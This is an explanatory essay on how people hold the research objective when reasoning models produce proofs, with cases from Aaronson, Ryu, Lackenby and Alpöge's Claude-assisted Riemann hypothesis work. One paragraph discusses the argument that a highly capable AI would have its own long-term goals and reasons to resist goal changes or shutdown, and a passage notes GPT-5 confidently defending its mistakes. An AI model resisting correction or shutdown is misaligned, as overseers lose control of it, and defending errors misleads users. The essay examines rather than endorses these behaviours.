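# Who holds the research goal when scientists work with AI: human direction in AI-assisted mathematics and computer science

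## What does it mean for a person to hold the research objective?

Mathematicians have long shared their work with computers. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the Four Colour Theorem in 1976, they found a strategy that reduced the problem to finitely many cases, and a computer checked them. The computer's share of the work has grown since 2025. Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists now publish results in which a *reasoning model*, a language model trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, supplied the proof or the idea that made the proof possible. People still chose the problem, often broke it into pieces, rejected bad answers and checked the rest. We need some terms to work out how much of this human work the results required.

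### Episodes and scaffolds

A language model writes one token (roughly a word) at a time. Each token depends on the text in the model's context window, which contains the instructions, any supplied documents, and whatever the model has written so far. An *episode* is one run of a model from its instructions to its final output.

AI systems can sometimes solve research problems within a single episode. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems with no published solutions. Each system had 24 hours to solve the problems without further interaction. The simplest entry the rules allowed was a single prompt per problem to a public model, which is a nearly pure example of an episode. Expert referees passed at least one solution for each of seven problems.

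The model is unchanged when an episode ends. The approaches that failed, the half-finished lemma and the reason the question mattered are lost unless a person or a program saves them and puts them into the next run. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine learning researchers, lists this as a limitation of working with a chatbot, where each session starts from nothing unless the user supplies the context again.

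A program called a *scaffold* (often "harness") can do the saving. It starts the model's runs, stores notes between them and determines what runs next. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which manages the model's context, the only information available to the model. In Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system for research mathematics, one component writes a solution, another looks for errors and a third revises. They take turns until a solution passes the check or the attempts run out. The scaffold that Zimmer and colleagues built keeps three files: instructions that the model reads at the start of every session, a running report, and a to-do list. Their longest unattended session lasted over 20 hours.

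So a scaffold can stretch a piece of work far beyond one episode. But somebody has to put an aim into it. In the set-up of Zimmer and colleagues, the researcher brings the question, the criteria for judging an answer and any earlier attempts. The model asks for clarification and drafts a plan, and the researcher approves the plan before the long run begins. (Other scaffolds pick the problems too.)

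### The objective and the work around it

The *persistent research objective* is the aim that outlasts any one episode. It covers which question is under study, why, when to change course and when to stop, and the person who holds it decides these things. The objective is more than a problem statement. "Prove or disprove the following" fits into a prompt, but instructions for what to do if the statement turns out to be false, or true for a boring reason, usually can't be included because nobody has thought about that yet. Zimmer and colleagues point out that researchers rarely pursue an objective fixed at the outset, since they keep having to decide when to reformulate a conjecture and how to respond to unexpected results.

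Around the objective sits the work itself, which divides into five parts.

*Problem selection* means deciding which question to work on, whether new or existing. It draws on *research taste*, the ability to judge which questions, experiments or ideas are worth pursuing. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *First Proof*, an earlier set of ten test problems, that most of the important parts of modern research lie in working out what the question is and building a framework in which someone can answer it. Their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which had to wait until William Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new way to describe how such objects change. Their test covered only the last and best-specified stage of research, proving statements that somebody had already formulated. The second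 batch did the same because its organisers had no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI system can produce an interesting conjecture.

*Decomposition* means splitting a problem into smaller questions that a person or a model can attempt separately. *Steering* means giving mathematical direction after the problem is set, such as a lemma, a correction or a change of approach. Just saying "keep going" does not count as steering.

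*Filtering* means deciding which of a model's outputs deserve a careful check, and it can take a minute. It is easily confused with *verification*, which means establishing that an argument is correct and proves the intended statement, and which can take weeks. A computer can do part of the verification. *Lean* is a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. A proof that passes does prove its formal statement, but Lean doesn't check whether that statement captures what the mathematicians meant. Liu reports a dispute over this question for a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which came with about 230,000 lines of Lean.

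The *yield* of an arrangement is the share of attempted problems that end in a correct result answering the original question.

These five parts cover what it takes to answer one question correctly, but research involves more. Liu divides research into six stages, three of which come after the answer is found: understanding why a proof works, communicating it, and applying it elsewhere.

### Forty chats about one question

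The following example illustrates these parts. Its mathematics is real and was settled years ago, but the graph theorist and her three weeks are invented.

A researcher is writing a paper on timetabling. She could shorten it if she knew how large an independent set, meaning a set of points no two of which are joined, must exist in a certain kind of network. In these networks, no point has more than three neighbours, and no three points are all joined to one another. She guesses that the largest independent set always contains at least three eighths of the points.

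In the first nine chats she asks a reasoning model for a full proof. She rejects seven answers almost at once because they rest on lemmas that the model asserted without proof. She reads the other two line by line. One contains the correct observation that a smallest counterexample cannot have a point with exactly one neighbour. If that point and its neighbour are deleted, the point can be added back to a large independent set in what remains. Deleting the two points lowers the set size that the guess requires by three quarters, and adding the point back enlarges the set by one. The other answer applies the same method to points with two neighbours, where it fails because deleting three points lowers the required size by nine eighths and the set still gains only one point.

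She now splits the question according to how many neighbours a point has and pastes the correct observation at the top of every new chat. In the seventeenth chat, the model produces a network of fourteen points whose largest independent set has five points. She confirms this with a short program that tries every subset. The result disproves her guess, which required at least three eighths of the fourteen points, or 5.25.

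The model has done well in this episode, and she now decides what happens next. She could lower the fraction, or drop the question and accept a longer paper. Instead she keeps the three eighths and restricts the question to planar networks, the ones that can be drawn without crossing lines, because her timetables never produce any others. The observation about points with one neighbour still holds there, so she keeps it. In the twenty-ninth chat she tells the model to stop deleting single points and look at short cycles. The fortieth chat settles the last case. She spends two days checking the whole argument and then stops. The obvious next question is about networks with four neighbours per point, but her paper doesn't need it.

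The model supplied nearly all the mathematics. She broke the problem into parts and gave the model one substantive piece of guidance, though a stronger model might have needed neither. She also filtered and verified its output, some of which a scaffold with a good checker could have done. The choice of question and the change of course after the seventeenth chat, by contrast, depended on a fact about timetables that appeared in none of the forty chats. If she had typed it in, the model might well have recommended planar networks, but someone would still have had to bring that recommendation into the eighteenth chat and act on it.

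Real cases can look much like this. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at UCLA, took up a question from 1983 about whether a widely used optimisation method always settles on an answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, ChatGPT kept returning wrong proofs that contained useful partial results. Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and included them in the next prompt until the proof was complete.

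This matters for AI safety because some people hold that an AI able to do very hard things must have long-term goals of its own, since hard things take a long time and something has to keep the work on course through setbacks. If they are right, an AI good enough for frontier science would also have reasons to resist anybody who tried to change its goals or switch it off. Mathematics done with reasoning models seems, on its face, to show that an AI can have the capability without the long-term goal. The model does difficult work for an hour or a day, and a person holds the goal that guides the work over weeks.

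### What "autonomous" covers

Reports of AI results in mathematics often call them autonomous, a term that needs careful definition. To make it more precise, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced Aletheia, proposes giving each result two grades. The first records how much the AI contributed: H for primarily human work with secondary AI input, C for collaboration, and A for essentially autonomous work. The second rates the result's importance to mathematics from 0 to 4, regardless of who found it. The paper's examples of a 4 are the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture.

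They then graded their own results. The Erdős problems in the table come from a public list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

| Significance | H: primarily human | C: collaboration | A: essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty | | | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1, minor novelty | | | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2, publishable research | Complexity bounds for a decision problem; arithmetic volumes | Generalisation of Erdős problem 1051; independence polynomials | Eigenweights |
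| 3, major advance | | | |
| 4, landmark breakthrough | | | |

The best thing about the scheme is that it keeps the two scales separate, since a fully autonomous proof can be trivial and a landmark result can come from a collaboration. The rows that were empty in early 2026 did not stay empty. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane, a result that, by Liu's account, many mathematicians consider worthy of a top journal. In November, Liu also records, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of a short note and about 17 million lines of Lean.

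The letter A is harder to interpret. It describes who produced the mathematics after the question was posed, and Feng and colleagues allow it even though people posed the question. Their one publishable result at level A is the eigenweights paper. Eigenweights are constants in a formula in arithmetic geometry. Tony Feng and two other mathematicians had encountered them in their own research and could calculate some, but did not know how to calculate the rest. They had put one family with a known answer into an internal benchmark. Early models failed on it, but a later one succeeded, and the three mathematicians preferred its solution to their own and used it in their paper. That success encouraged the team to give Aletheia the general problem. The published log has only three human entries, each requesting the eigenweights of a different type of group. Aletheia answered each correctly without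 further help. A person then wrote the paper, because the team holds that only people can be accountable for one.

"Essentially autonomous" fairly describes the proof but not the project, because people found the question, noticed that a model had become good enough to try it, and asked the model for the cases in order.

The grade also doesn't show who checked the answer. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. Its own checking component passed 212 answers. Over the following weeks a group of mathematicians narrowed these down, and specialists vetted those that remained. They found 13 correct answers to the question Erdős had meant to ask, just under 2 percent of the 700 problems. Four of the 13 were new and appear in the table under A. People and the model divided the work similarly in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a study of problems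 about Banach spaces (a kind of infinite-dimensional space). For its main set of problems, people made a deliberately demanding selection, the model searched for proofs without help, and people then verified and edited its output.

Other scales include the missing items. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, separates initiative and execution from scientific judgment, because a system can automate research tasks without automating the judgment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has a level at which a system formulates subsidiary questions but stays inside a broad domain that people have defined. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open language model for mathematics and search, draws the sharpest line. At its fourth level, an AI plans and carries out work within objectives that people have set, and only at the fifth does it also identify the objectives. The developers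 rated the AI's part in their own research tasks between the second and fourth levels. The eigenweights result, despite its A rating, would also belong at the fourth.

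## What did researchers do themselves when they steered a model through a proof?

Aletheia needed no further mathematical help once Feng and his colleagues had asked for the eigenweights. In other results from 2025 and 2026, people kept contributing after setting the question. Some only told the model why an answer was wrong, while others filled a gap in its argument or gave it a strategy for the whole proof. Nearly all the evidence about who did what comes from the people involved, who mostly wrote about attempts that succeeded. Several of them work for the company that built the model. Their accounts show fairly well what steering involves, but not how often it works.

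### Half an hour on a matrix

In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, posted a paper with Freek Witteveen of the Dutch research institute CWI. Aaronson writes in *The QMA Singularity* (2025) that it was his first paper in which an AI supplied a key technical step of the main proof.

The paper is about QMA, a class of yes-or-no problems. A prover called Merlin sends a quantum state to a verifier called Arthur, who runs a quantum computation of reasonable length on it and accepts or rejects. If the answer is yes, some state makes Arthur accept with probability at least 2/3. If the answer is no, Arthur accepts with probability at most 1/3 whatever Merlin sends. Complexity theorists have long wondered whether they can raise the 2/3 to exactly 1. In June 2025 Witteveen and Stacey Jeffery got extremely close, leaving a gap of one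 over a doubly exponential number. Their method was "black-box", meaning it uses Arthur's procedure without looking at how it works.

Witteveen presented the result to Aaronson's group in August. Later that day Aaronson asked him whether black-box methods could shrink the gap any further, and about a week later the two had a proof that no black-box method could. The problem came out of a conversation between two specialists, one of whom had just set the record.

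One step of the proof concerned a huge matrix E(θ) whose entries depend on an angle θ. Its largest eigenvalue is Arthur's best chance of accepting at that angle. Aaronson and Witteveen had to show that this eigenvalue can't start out near 0 and then spend a long stretch of angles absurdly close to 1. Aaronson put the question to GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model. Five minutes later it returned a confident answer that he could tell was wrong, and he told it how he knew. The next answer was better, and they went on like this for a few rounds. Within half an hour the model had suggested looking at the function

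Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = Σ 1/(1 − λᵢ(θ)),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. If any eigenvalue comes close to 1, its term in the sum becomes enormous. The whole sum is also a ratio of two polynomials of manageable degree, and mathematicians have theorems about how fast such ratios can grow. Aaronson and Witteveen checked that the idea worked without any help from AI.

Aaronson's part in that half hour was to refute wrong answers, which took expertise but no new idea. He is "pretty sure" that he and Witteveen would have solved the problem themselves in a week or two. Readers of his post pointed out that close relatives of the function are standard tools in random matrix theory and had been used elsewhere to control exactly this kind of eigenvalue. Aaronson agreed that the suggestion should have been obvious to him and Witteveen, but he thought it still mattered because much of research consists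 of failing to see things that should have been obvious.

One of those readers, Phillip Harris, proposed something simpler, the determinant of I − E(θ). He joined the paper as an author, and the revised version of *Limits to black-box amplification in QMA* (Aaronson, Harris and Witteveen, 2025) uses this determinant in its proof. It is the product of the factors 1 − λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of E(θ). Let δ be the gap between Arthur's acceptance probability and 1 when he should accept. At every angle where he should accept, one factor is at most δ, so the product is too. At the single angle where he should reject, every factor is at least 2/3, so the product is at least (2/3)^q, where q is the number of dimensions of Merlin's state. The determinant is a trigonometric polynomial of degree 2tq, where t counts Arthur's uses of the black box, and its degree limits how fast it can grow.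 If the accepting angles stop a distance u short of the rejecting one, then δ must be at least (2/3)^q · e^(−16utq). Since q is exponential in the size of the problem, δ can be doubly exponentially small but no smaller.

GPT-5 got two experts unstuck by suggesting a function, which a blog commenter then improved on. GPT-5's function required a less familiar theorem, about ratios of polynomials, and a whole interval of rejecting angles. The paper now mentions that function only in its statement on the use of AI.

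### Ryu and the wandering ball

Ernest Ryu's proof, a month later, took more of his time and more of his own mathematics. He studied Yurii Nesterov's 1983 method for finding the lowest point of a function. The method behaves a little like a ball rolling downhill with momentum. Theorists knew that the ball's height approaches the minimum quickly, with an error that shrinks like 1/k² after k steps. They didn't know whether the ball comes to rest or, if the valley has a flat floor, might drift along it forever.

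The fullest account of the work is OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025), which also promotes the company's product. Ryu chose the problem himself. He and several others had tried it years before, and he suspected that it had a simple solution that people had missed. He worked for about twelve hours over three days and went through nearly a dozen approaches, immediately dropping any that looked hopeless. The breakthrough came when the model suggested a way to restructure the equations behind the method. The suggestion was wrong as written, but Ryu saw a feature in it that looked meaningful, developed that feature on his own, and then asked the model narrower questions to test it.

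Jang and Ryu (2025) split the problem into two stages. In *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, they first treat an idealised ball that moves continuously, then adapt the argument to the real method, which moves in steps. For the second stage, they gave the model the continuous proof and stated the theorem they wanted next, according to a summary in *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025).

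The short continuous proof uses an energy, defined for each lowest point z, that never increases along the ball's path and so settles to a limit. Suppose the ball keeps returning close to two different lowest points, z₁ and z₂. Subtracting the energy for z₂ from the energy for z₁ cancels the terms that depend on the ball's height and on the square of its speed. This leaves a simple equation for the difference between the ball's squared distances to z₁ and z₂, which forces that difference to settle to a single value. But the difference is −‖z₁ − z₂‖² whenever the ball is near z₁ and +‖z₁ − z₂‖² whenever it is near z₂. A single limit can equal both only if z₁ and z₂ are the same point.

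Earlier researchers had estimated two integrals, an approach that works when the friction on the ball is stronger than in Nesterov's method. Jang and Ryu conjecture that the integrals may be infinite in Nesterov's own case, which would mean the usual approach could not work there. Ryu describes GPT-5 as a collaborator with odd ideas from neighbouring fields, which is useful in that situation. He credits it with several of the key steps, though it could not put them together into a proof. He checked the steps himself, sometimes after the model had checked them in a fresh chat, and he wrote the paper.

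The model also affected how long Ryu kept going. He thinks that without it the work would have taken weeks, and he would have given up after three days of no progress. He still decided for himself to continue, but he did so because the model kept producing ideas that seemed worth another evening of work.

Jang and Ryu announced the continuous result on 21 October 2025 and the full one on 24 October. That day, another team sent them its own proof for the method with steps, which built on the first announcement and was independent of the second. This proof also covered infinite-dimensional spaces and a related algorithm. The hard part was finding the continuous argument, since other specialists needed at most three days to extend it to the method with steps once it was public.

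### A warm-up question about black holes

Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, collected about a dozen such experiences from OpenAI staff and outside scientists. They warn that GPT-5 could make mistakes confidently, defend them when challenged and confuse its users, and that small details of a prompt could change the result. They therefore still wanted an expert in charge.

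The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. The model reasoned for five minutes and wrongly answered that the equation had no interesting symmetries. Lupsasca opened a new session and first asked about the much easier flat-space version, which the model got right in about ten minutes. He then repeated his original question word for word, and the model gave the correct symmetries after another eighteen minutes.

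Lupsasca helped only by asking one easier question, but he had to know that the two equations were closely related to choose it. He also knew that the model's first answer was false, because he had already found the symmetries himself, in a paper that the model had no access to. Researchers normally don't know the answer in advance, and one who didn't might have believed that first answer and moved on.

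The need for such help also depends on the model. Sébastien Bubeck, then at OpenAI, gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper on optimisation and asked it to improve the main theorem, which guaranteed good behaviour for step sizes up to 1/L (L measures how sharply the function curves). The model proved the guarantee up to 1.5/L. OpenAI's internal models, which could reason for hours, derived the true limit of 1.75/L without seeing the paper.

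### Lackenby reads a rejected proof

By 2026 mathematicians could hand a problem to a scaffold that ran many models at once. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Google DeepMind. A coordinating agent agrees on the question with the user and sets up parallel lines of work, each of which produces a report. Other agents review the reports and can refuse to approve them.

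Marc Lackenby, one of its first users, works on topology and group theory. He chose Problem 21.10 from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of open questions about groups. A presentation describes a group by listing generators and the relations they must satisfy. The problem asks whether every finite group has a finite presentation in which deleting any one relation makes the group infinite.

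Lackenby typed in the statement. The system confirmed what it meant and started two lines of work, one to prove it and one to disprove it. The first report contained a proof that the system had marked as incorrect because a reviewing agent had found a flaw. Lackenby read it anyway. He thought the strategy "really, really clever" and realised that he knew how to get round the flaw. He explained how, and the system wrote out a complete proof that the answer to the problem is yes. Lackenby then generalised the result, added examples and sent the paper back for a last review, which found two minor issues for him to fix.

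The system had found its strategy in an unusual way. An agent had written a program to look for presentations that do have a relation to spare, and the program found two. The agent used these to work out a general way of making more. It recognised that this didn't disprove anything, since a group with one bad presentation may also have a good one, and it submitted a report that ended with a sharper conjecture. One of the reviewing agents then noticed a method that might prove the original statement, and the first agent agreed and changed direction without anyone telling it to.

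The software itself changed course here, which is part of holding an objective, but only within a question that Lackenby had set. His own mathematical contribution was one repair. It mattered because the system's filter had discarded the draft, correctly by its own standard, and only someone who knew the area could see that the broken proof was nearly a good one. Lackenby likewise concludes that the system works best for users who already know the field. Zheng and colleagues chose this case to showcase the system, and they acknowledge that other users found it less effective.

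### Two teams and fourteen variables

The most informative Boolean function conjecture is about sending a random string of bits down a noisy line that flips each bit with some fixed probability. The receiver sees only the garbled string and uses it to infer one yes-or-no fact about the original, chosen beforehand. Courtade and Kumar conjectured in 2013 that the receiver can't get more information about any such fact than about the value of a single bit. If the line flips 11 percent of bits, for example, the receiver gets about half a bit of information about that value, and no other yes-or-no fact should do better. Chen, Gohari and colleagues (2026) proved the conjecture in *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture*, a collaboration between Google researchers, who ran the AI, and information theorists at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

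In 2025 the Hong Kong team had already shown how to reduce the conjecture, for strings of any length, to a single inequality about pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1. The inequality contains a "candidate" function that someone has to guess. The team had proposed a candidate that would settle the balanced case, where the answer is yes for exactly half of all strings, but had not managed to prove the inequality.

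The Google team was working on the same conjecture with Gemini inside Stellar Colosseum, a scaffold that runs many agents on one problem. The system found counterexamples to a more general statement in an appendix to the Hong Kong paper. The counterexamples did not disprove the main conjecture, but they showed that the approach needed stronger bounds. The Google researchers wrote to the Hong Kong researchers, who derived new bounds, and the two teams began working together.

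For unbalanced functions, the Hong Kong team then supplied a new candidate, which takes the larger of two functions' values at each point. This turned the whole conjecture into an optimisation problem with fourteen variables. The worst case needs at most five points in a square, with ten numbers for their positions and four for their probabilities, since the fifth probability follows from the others. Fourteen variables are too many to handle directly. The AI led the work from there, dividing the possibilities into regions, finding arguments for the difficult ones near the boundary, and covering the rest with computer calculations that rigorously track rounding errors.

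Chen and colleagues credit AI with the overwhelming majority of the new ideas and results in the paper, but call the human contribution critical. The few ideas that people supplied included the strategy that guided the rest. The Hong Kong team also provided one of the principal bounds outright, and in some phases people had to tell the model which coordinates to use or which estimate would close a remaining region.

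In another phase, the move from the balanced to the unbalanced case, the model "operated entirely without human input". This seems to conflict with the statement that people supplied the candidate for the unbalanced case. Presumably the model worked alone once it had the candidate. That would still be a lot of work, since the unbalanced case takes up a whole part of a very long paper. The teams then used AI models to translate the proof into Lean, which checked all of it.

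Vu Khac Ky and Tuan Tran proved the conjecture at almost the same time by a substantially different method, and the two groups arranged to post their papers together. Shortly afterwards, Mahdavifar and Beirami shared a third proof. They say that AI systems produced its detailed derivations, while they gave high-level direction, feedback and a final review. The Hong Kong strategy was therefore only one way to prove the conjecture, and at least one other group seems to have steered its AI less. It is hard to say how much less, since "high-level direction" could easily include something as valuable as a good candidate function.

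### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. One version uses the von Mangoldt sum, which adds the logarithm of p for each power of a prime p up to X. The total stays close to X, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that it never differs from X by much more than √X.

Levent Alpöge, the number theorist who released the proof on 20 November 2026, is a junior fellow at Harvard's Society of Fellows, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Most of what is known about how he and Claude found the proof comes from his four-page note, much of which Mowshowitz reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

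Alpöge had chosen the problem long before any model could help with it. As a student he secretly planned to attack it decades later, and he tried to learn every tool he might one day recognise in it. That preparation helped in October 2026, when OpenAI published a batch of mathematical results. The batch included an argument whose conclusion, Alpöge says, was weaker than one OpenAI had reached by another method. He recognised the argument at once as a version of Stepanov's with one ingredient missing.

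Stepanov's argument comes from a neighbouring problem, a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis that limits how many points a curve over a finite number system can have. Mathematicians proved this counterpart long ago, and Stepanov later found an elementary proof. He constructed a function that is zero many times over at every point of the curve, in the way that x³ is zero three times over at x = 0. If each point counts as m zeros, m is called the multiplicity. A function can't have more zeros than its degree allows, so the curve can have at most the degree divided by m points, and the bound gets better as m grows.

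The usual way to show that a zero is repeated is to differentiate. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so nobody could carry Stepanov's argument over directly to the primes. OpenAI's argument had the outline of Stepanov's but no multiplicity, and Alpöge set out to find the missing multiplicity.

His dated list of steps begins on 6 October with OpenAI's "Stepanov determinant". By 9 October he had a fact about repeated differentiation on elliptic curves with extra symmetry. From about 19 October he worked in a toy setting, a simpler situation for trying out ideas, where he had a new proof of the classical theorems of Weil and Deligne, the best-known relatives of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof relies on the signs of certain terms, which rule out cancellation between them. He says he saw only after he had this proof that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, given enough sleepless nights.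 On 20 October he and Claude switched for good to the von Mangoldt sum. The list ends on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

Alpöge says his main contribution came when the work had to move from the toy setting to the real problem. He had the two of them try to combine two quite different ideas from the toy setting, and he guided the work to the situation among the whole numbers that most resembled that setting. The ideas suggested using theta lifts. A theta lift takes an automorphic form, which is a highly symmetric function, and produces another one on a different group of symmetries. Each lift could serve as one unit of multiplicity, so a chain of lifts could do what differentiation does in Stepanov's argument.

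The remaining question was how long the chain should be. Claude proposed √X lifts for a von Mangoldt sum of length X. Alpöge says this line alone is enough to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs. Number theorists normally think about one theta lift or a few, and here the number grows without limit as X does. But he adds that in hindsight the number could hardly have been anything else, and √X is indeed the size of the error that the hypothesis allows.

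He also says where his own knowledge ran out. Once they had found a multiplicity of two on one family of groups and saw that further lifts would bring more, he knew they were going to succeed. He also knew he was out of his element, because he had never mastered automorphic forms on the larger groups involved, which he blames on youthful stubbornness. In his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Some of his vague intuitions worked out only because of Claude's technical command, and he finds those parts of the proof less familiar than the rest. For the parts where Claude was the expert, he admits to paraphrasing a machine-written summary that might make no sense.

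Claude also wrote up the argument in a document of more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem opened by stating that a real number different from one half is either larger or smaller than one half. Alpöge thought it inappropriate to publish the document and released only the Lean code. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran four machine checks on the code and found no errors. Rubinstein's own readable account of the mathematics remains unfinished.

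### How much did Alpöge matter?

A public argument over credit started at once. *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* (听雨, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that some people who replied to Alpöge online praised a historic achievement and others called him a thief. Some said that Claude had proved the hypothesis and he had merely pulled the trigger. A few days later, he said that he had received death threats.

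Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, takes the opposite view in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026). He argues that Alpöge drove the process and did much more than type in a request to solve the problem, and that current AI could not have done it alone. He quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, who said that "Levent made all the right (life) choices at the right time".

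Alpöge's note is hard to reconcile with the trigger-pulling view. The work required someone to recognize a famous method within a minor result, build a toy setting around it and find the right counterpart among the whole numbers, and the note credits him with all three steps. If the note is even roughly accurate, he steered the first half of the work with great skill.

Marcus is right about that much, but his stronger claim, that Claude couldn't have proved the hypothesis alone, doesn't follow from the fact that it didn't. Marcus himself hedges with "as far as I can tell". His picture of a mathematician who drove the whole process also fits the later stages badly, since Alpöge says that he could no longer keep up with them. Szegedy's remark supports a narrower point, because the life choices he mentions sound more like picking the problem, spending years preparing for it and being at Anthropic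 at the right moment than like correcting a lemma.

Those choices went against expert opinion. Mowshowitz reports that just before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and that as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. When somebody asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. The question was about timing, so the answer doesn't show that Claude would have advised against trying. Still, someone who used such forecasts to choose a problem in October 2026 would have picked a different one. Alpöge chose this problem and went days with hardly any sleep to finish it.

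Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about advanced AI and reads the proof mainly as a measure of what AI can do. On that reading, Alpöge's contribution hardly matters, because the later stages already show a model doing mathematics that a specialist could not do. This seems fair as a claim about capability, but it leaves open whether the model would have reached those stages by itself.

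Other people contributed too. Alpöge thanks seventeen people by name, without specifying what most of them did. Marcus points to the hundreds or more who spent years writing mathlib, the library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that Lean proofs like this one draw on. The starting point came from OpenAI, where Alpöge says people had shown good taste in what they chose to publish.

One experiment would do much to settle the matter. Somebody could give the same version of Claude the hypothesis and OpenAI's argument of 6 October, but not the toy setting, and let it work for six weeks without mathematical direction. The model would have to be that version or an older one, because later models may well have the proof in their training data.

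## How much is left for the person when the model needs no steering?

By August 2026, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had already run a cruder version of that experiment. He asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematics to it. Claude didn't prove it, but found a different theorem along the way. In several other cases that year, a person set a problem, added little or no mathematics, and got back a complete proof. People still had work to do in all of these cases, mostly before the model started and after it finished.

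### Working out what Erdős meant

In January 2026 an AI system solved Problem 728 on the Erdős list. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) calls it the first problem on the list that people regarded as fully resolved by AI acting autonomously.

The problem is to find how large a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Taken literally, this has a trivial answer, because if b equals n, the two products are equal and a + b − n equals a, which can be as large as you like. Erdős presumably wanted to exclude such cases, but the wording on the website left his intention unclear.

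On 4 January Kevin Barreto announced a proof. He had taken an informal argument from GPT-5.2 Pro and given it to Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. Readers of the website's forum pointed out that the proof settled only one version of a vague question, agreed on which version should count, and classed his result as partial. The next day he asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could cover the agreed version. The reply was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced the Lean proof.

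The final theorem requires a and b to stay between εn and (1 − ε)n for some fixed ε, which rules out the trivial answer. For any constants C₁ < C₂, it gives infinitely many examples whose gap lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the gap is k, and treats one prime p at a time. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times p divides the binomial coefficient "2m choose m" equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. The proof therefore needs an m that produces many carries for every prime up to 2k, while none of m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. (Larger primes cause no trouble.) Most numbers have both properties, and counting the exceptions shows that at least one m between M and 2M has them for all these primes at once.

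Some forum members thought at first that Barreto had given the model someone's mathematical observation. He said he hadn't, and Terence Tao vouched that the result was autonomous. But people did supply the statement to be proved, and they settled its wording only after seeing a proof of another version. Lean didn't help them settle the wording, and *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a computer check doesn't show that a result is new either.

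People also had to check whether the result was new. KoishiChan, a forum member who had often found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none for this one. On 11 January Carl Pomerance, who had published on closely related questions in 2015, replied to the forum that his old argument should give a similar result with one extra lemma. That lemma was identical to one in the AI's proof. The answer was new, but a specialist could easily have found it if anyone had asked him.

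### The question behind Gowers's prompts

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers deliberately looked for problems of this kind. A paper that introduces a new quantity usually raises more questions than its author has time to consider, so some of them are probably easy. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) describes what happened when he took several of these questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson.

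If you add h numbers from a set of k whole numbers, with repetition allowed, the number of different sums you can get depends on the set. Nathanson asked how large the numbers in the set must be to achieve every possible count. For sums of two, his construction used numbers up to 2ᵏ − 1. ChatGPT took 17 minutes to reduce this to about k², which is the best possible order of growth. Nathanson had in effect used powers of 2 because different pairs of them always have different sums, and ChatGPT replaced them with a well-known, much denser set that has the same property.

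Gowers was less hopeful about sums of h numbers. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had recently worked out which counts are possible when k is large, but his sets contained numbers exponentially large in k. The model first lowered the exponent from about k to slightly more than √k, which Rajagopal considers routine. Gowers then "got greedy" and asked for a polynomial bound. The model's reply was optimistic, with a couple of technical statements still to be checked. Gowers told it to check them and then write everything up. The model spent just under two hours on this part of the exchange, and Rajagopal judged the result almost certainly correct.

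Gowers puts his own mathematical input at zero. That seems right, but Rajagopal contributed a question, which he put to the model through Gowers and describes in a guest section of the same post. The oversized parts of his sets were geometric series such as 1, m, m², m³. He asked whether other sets had similar sums but contained only numbers of polynomial size, and he had no idea whether such sets existed.

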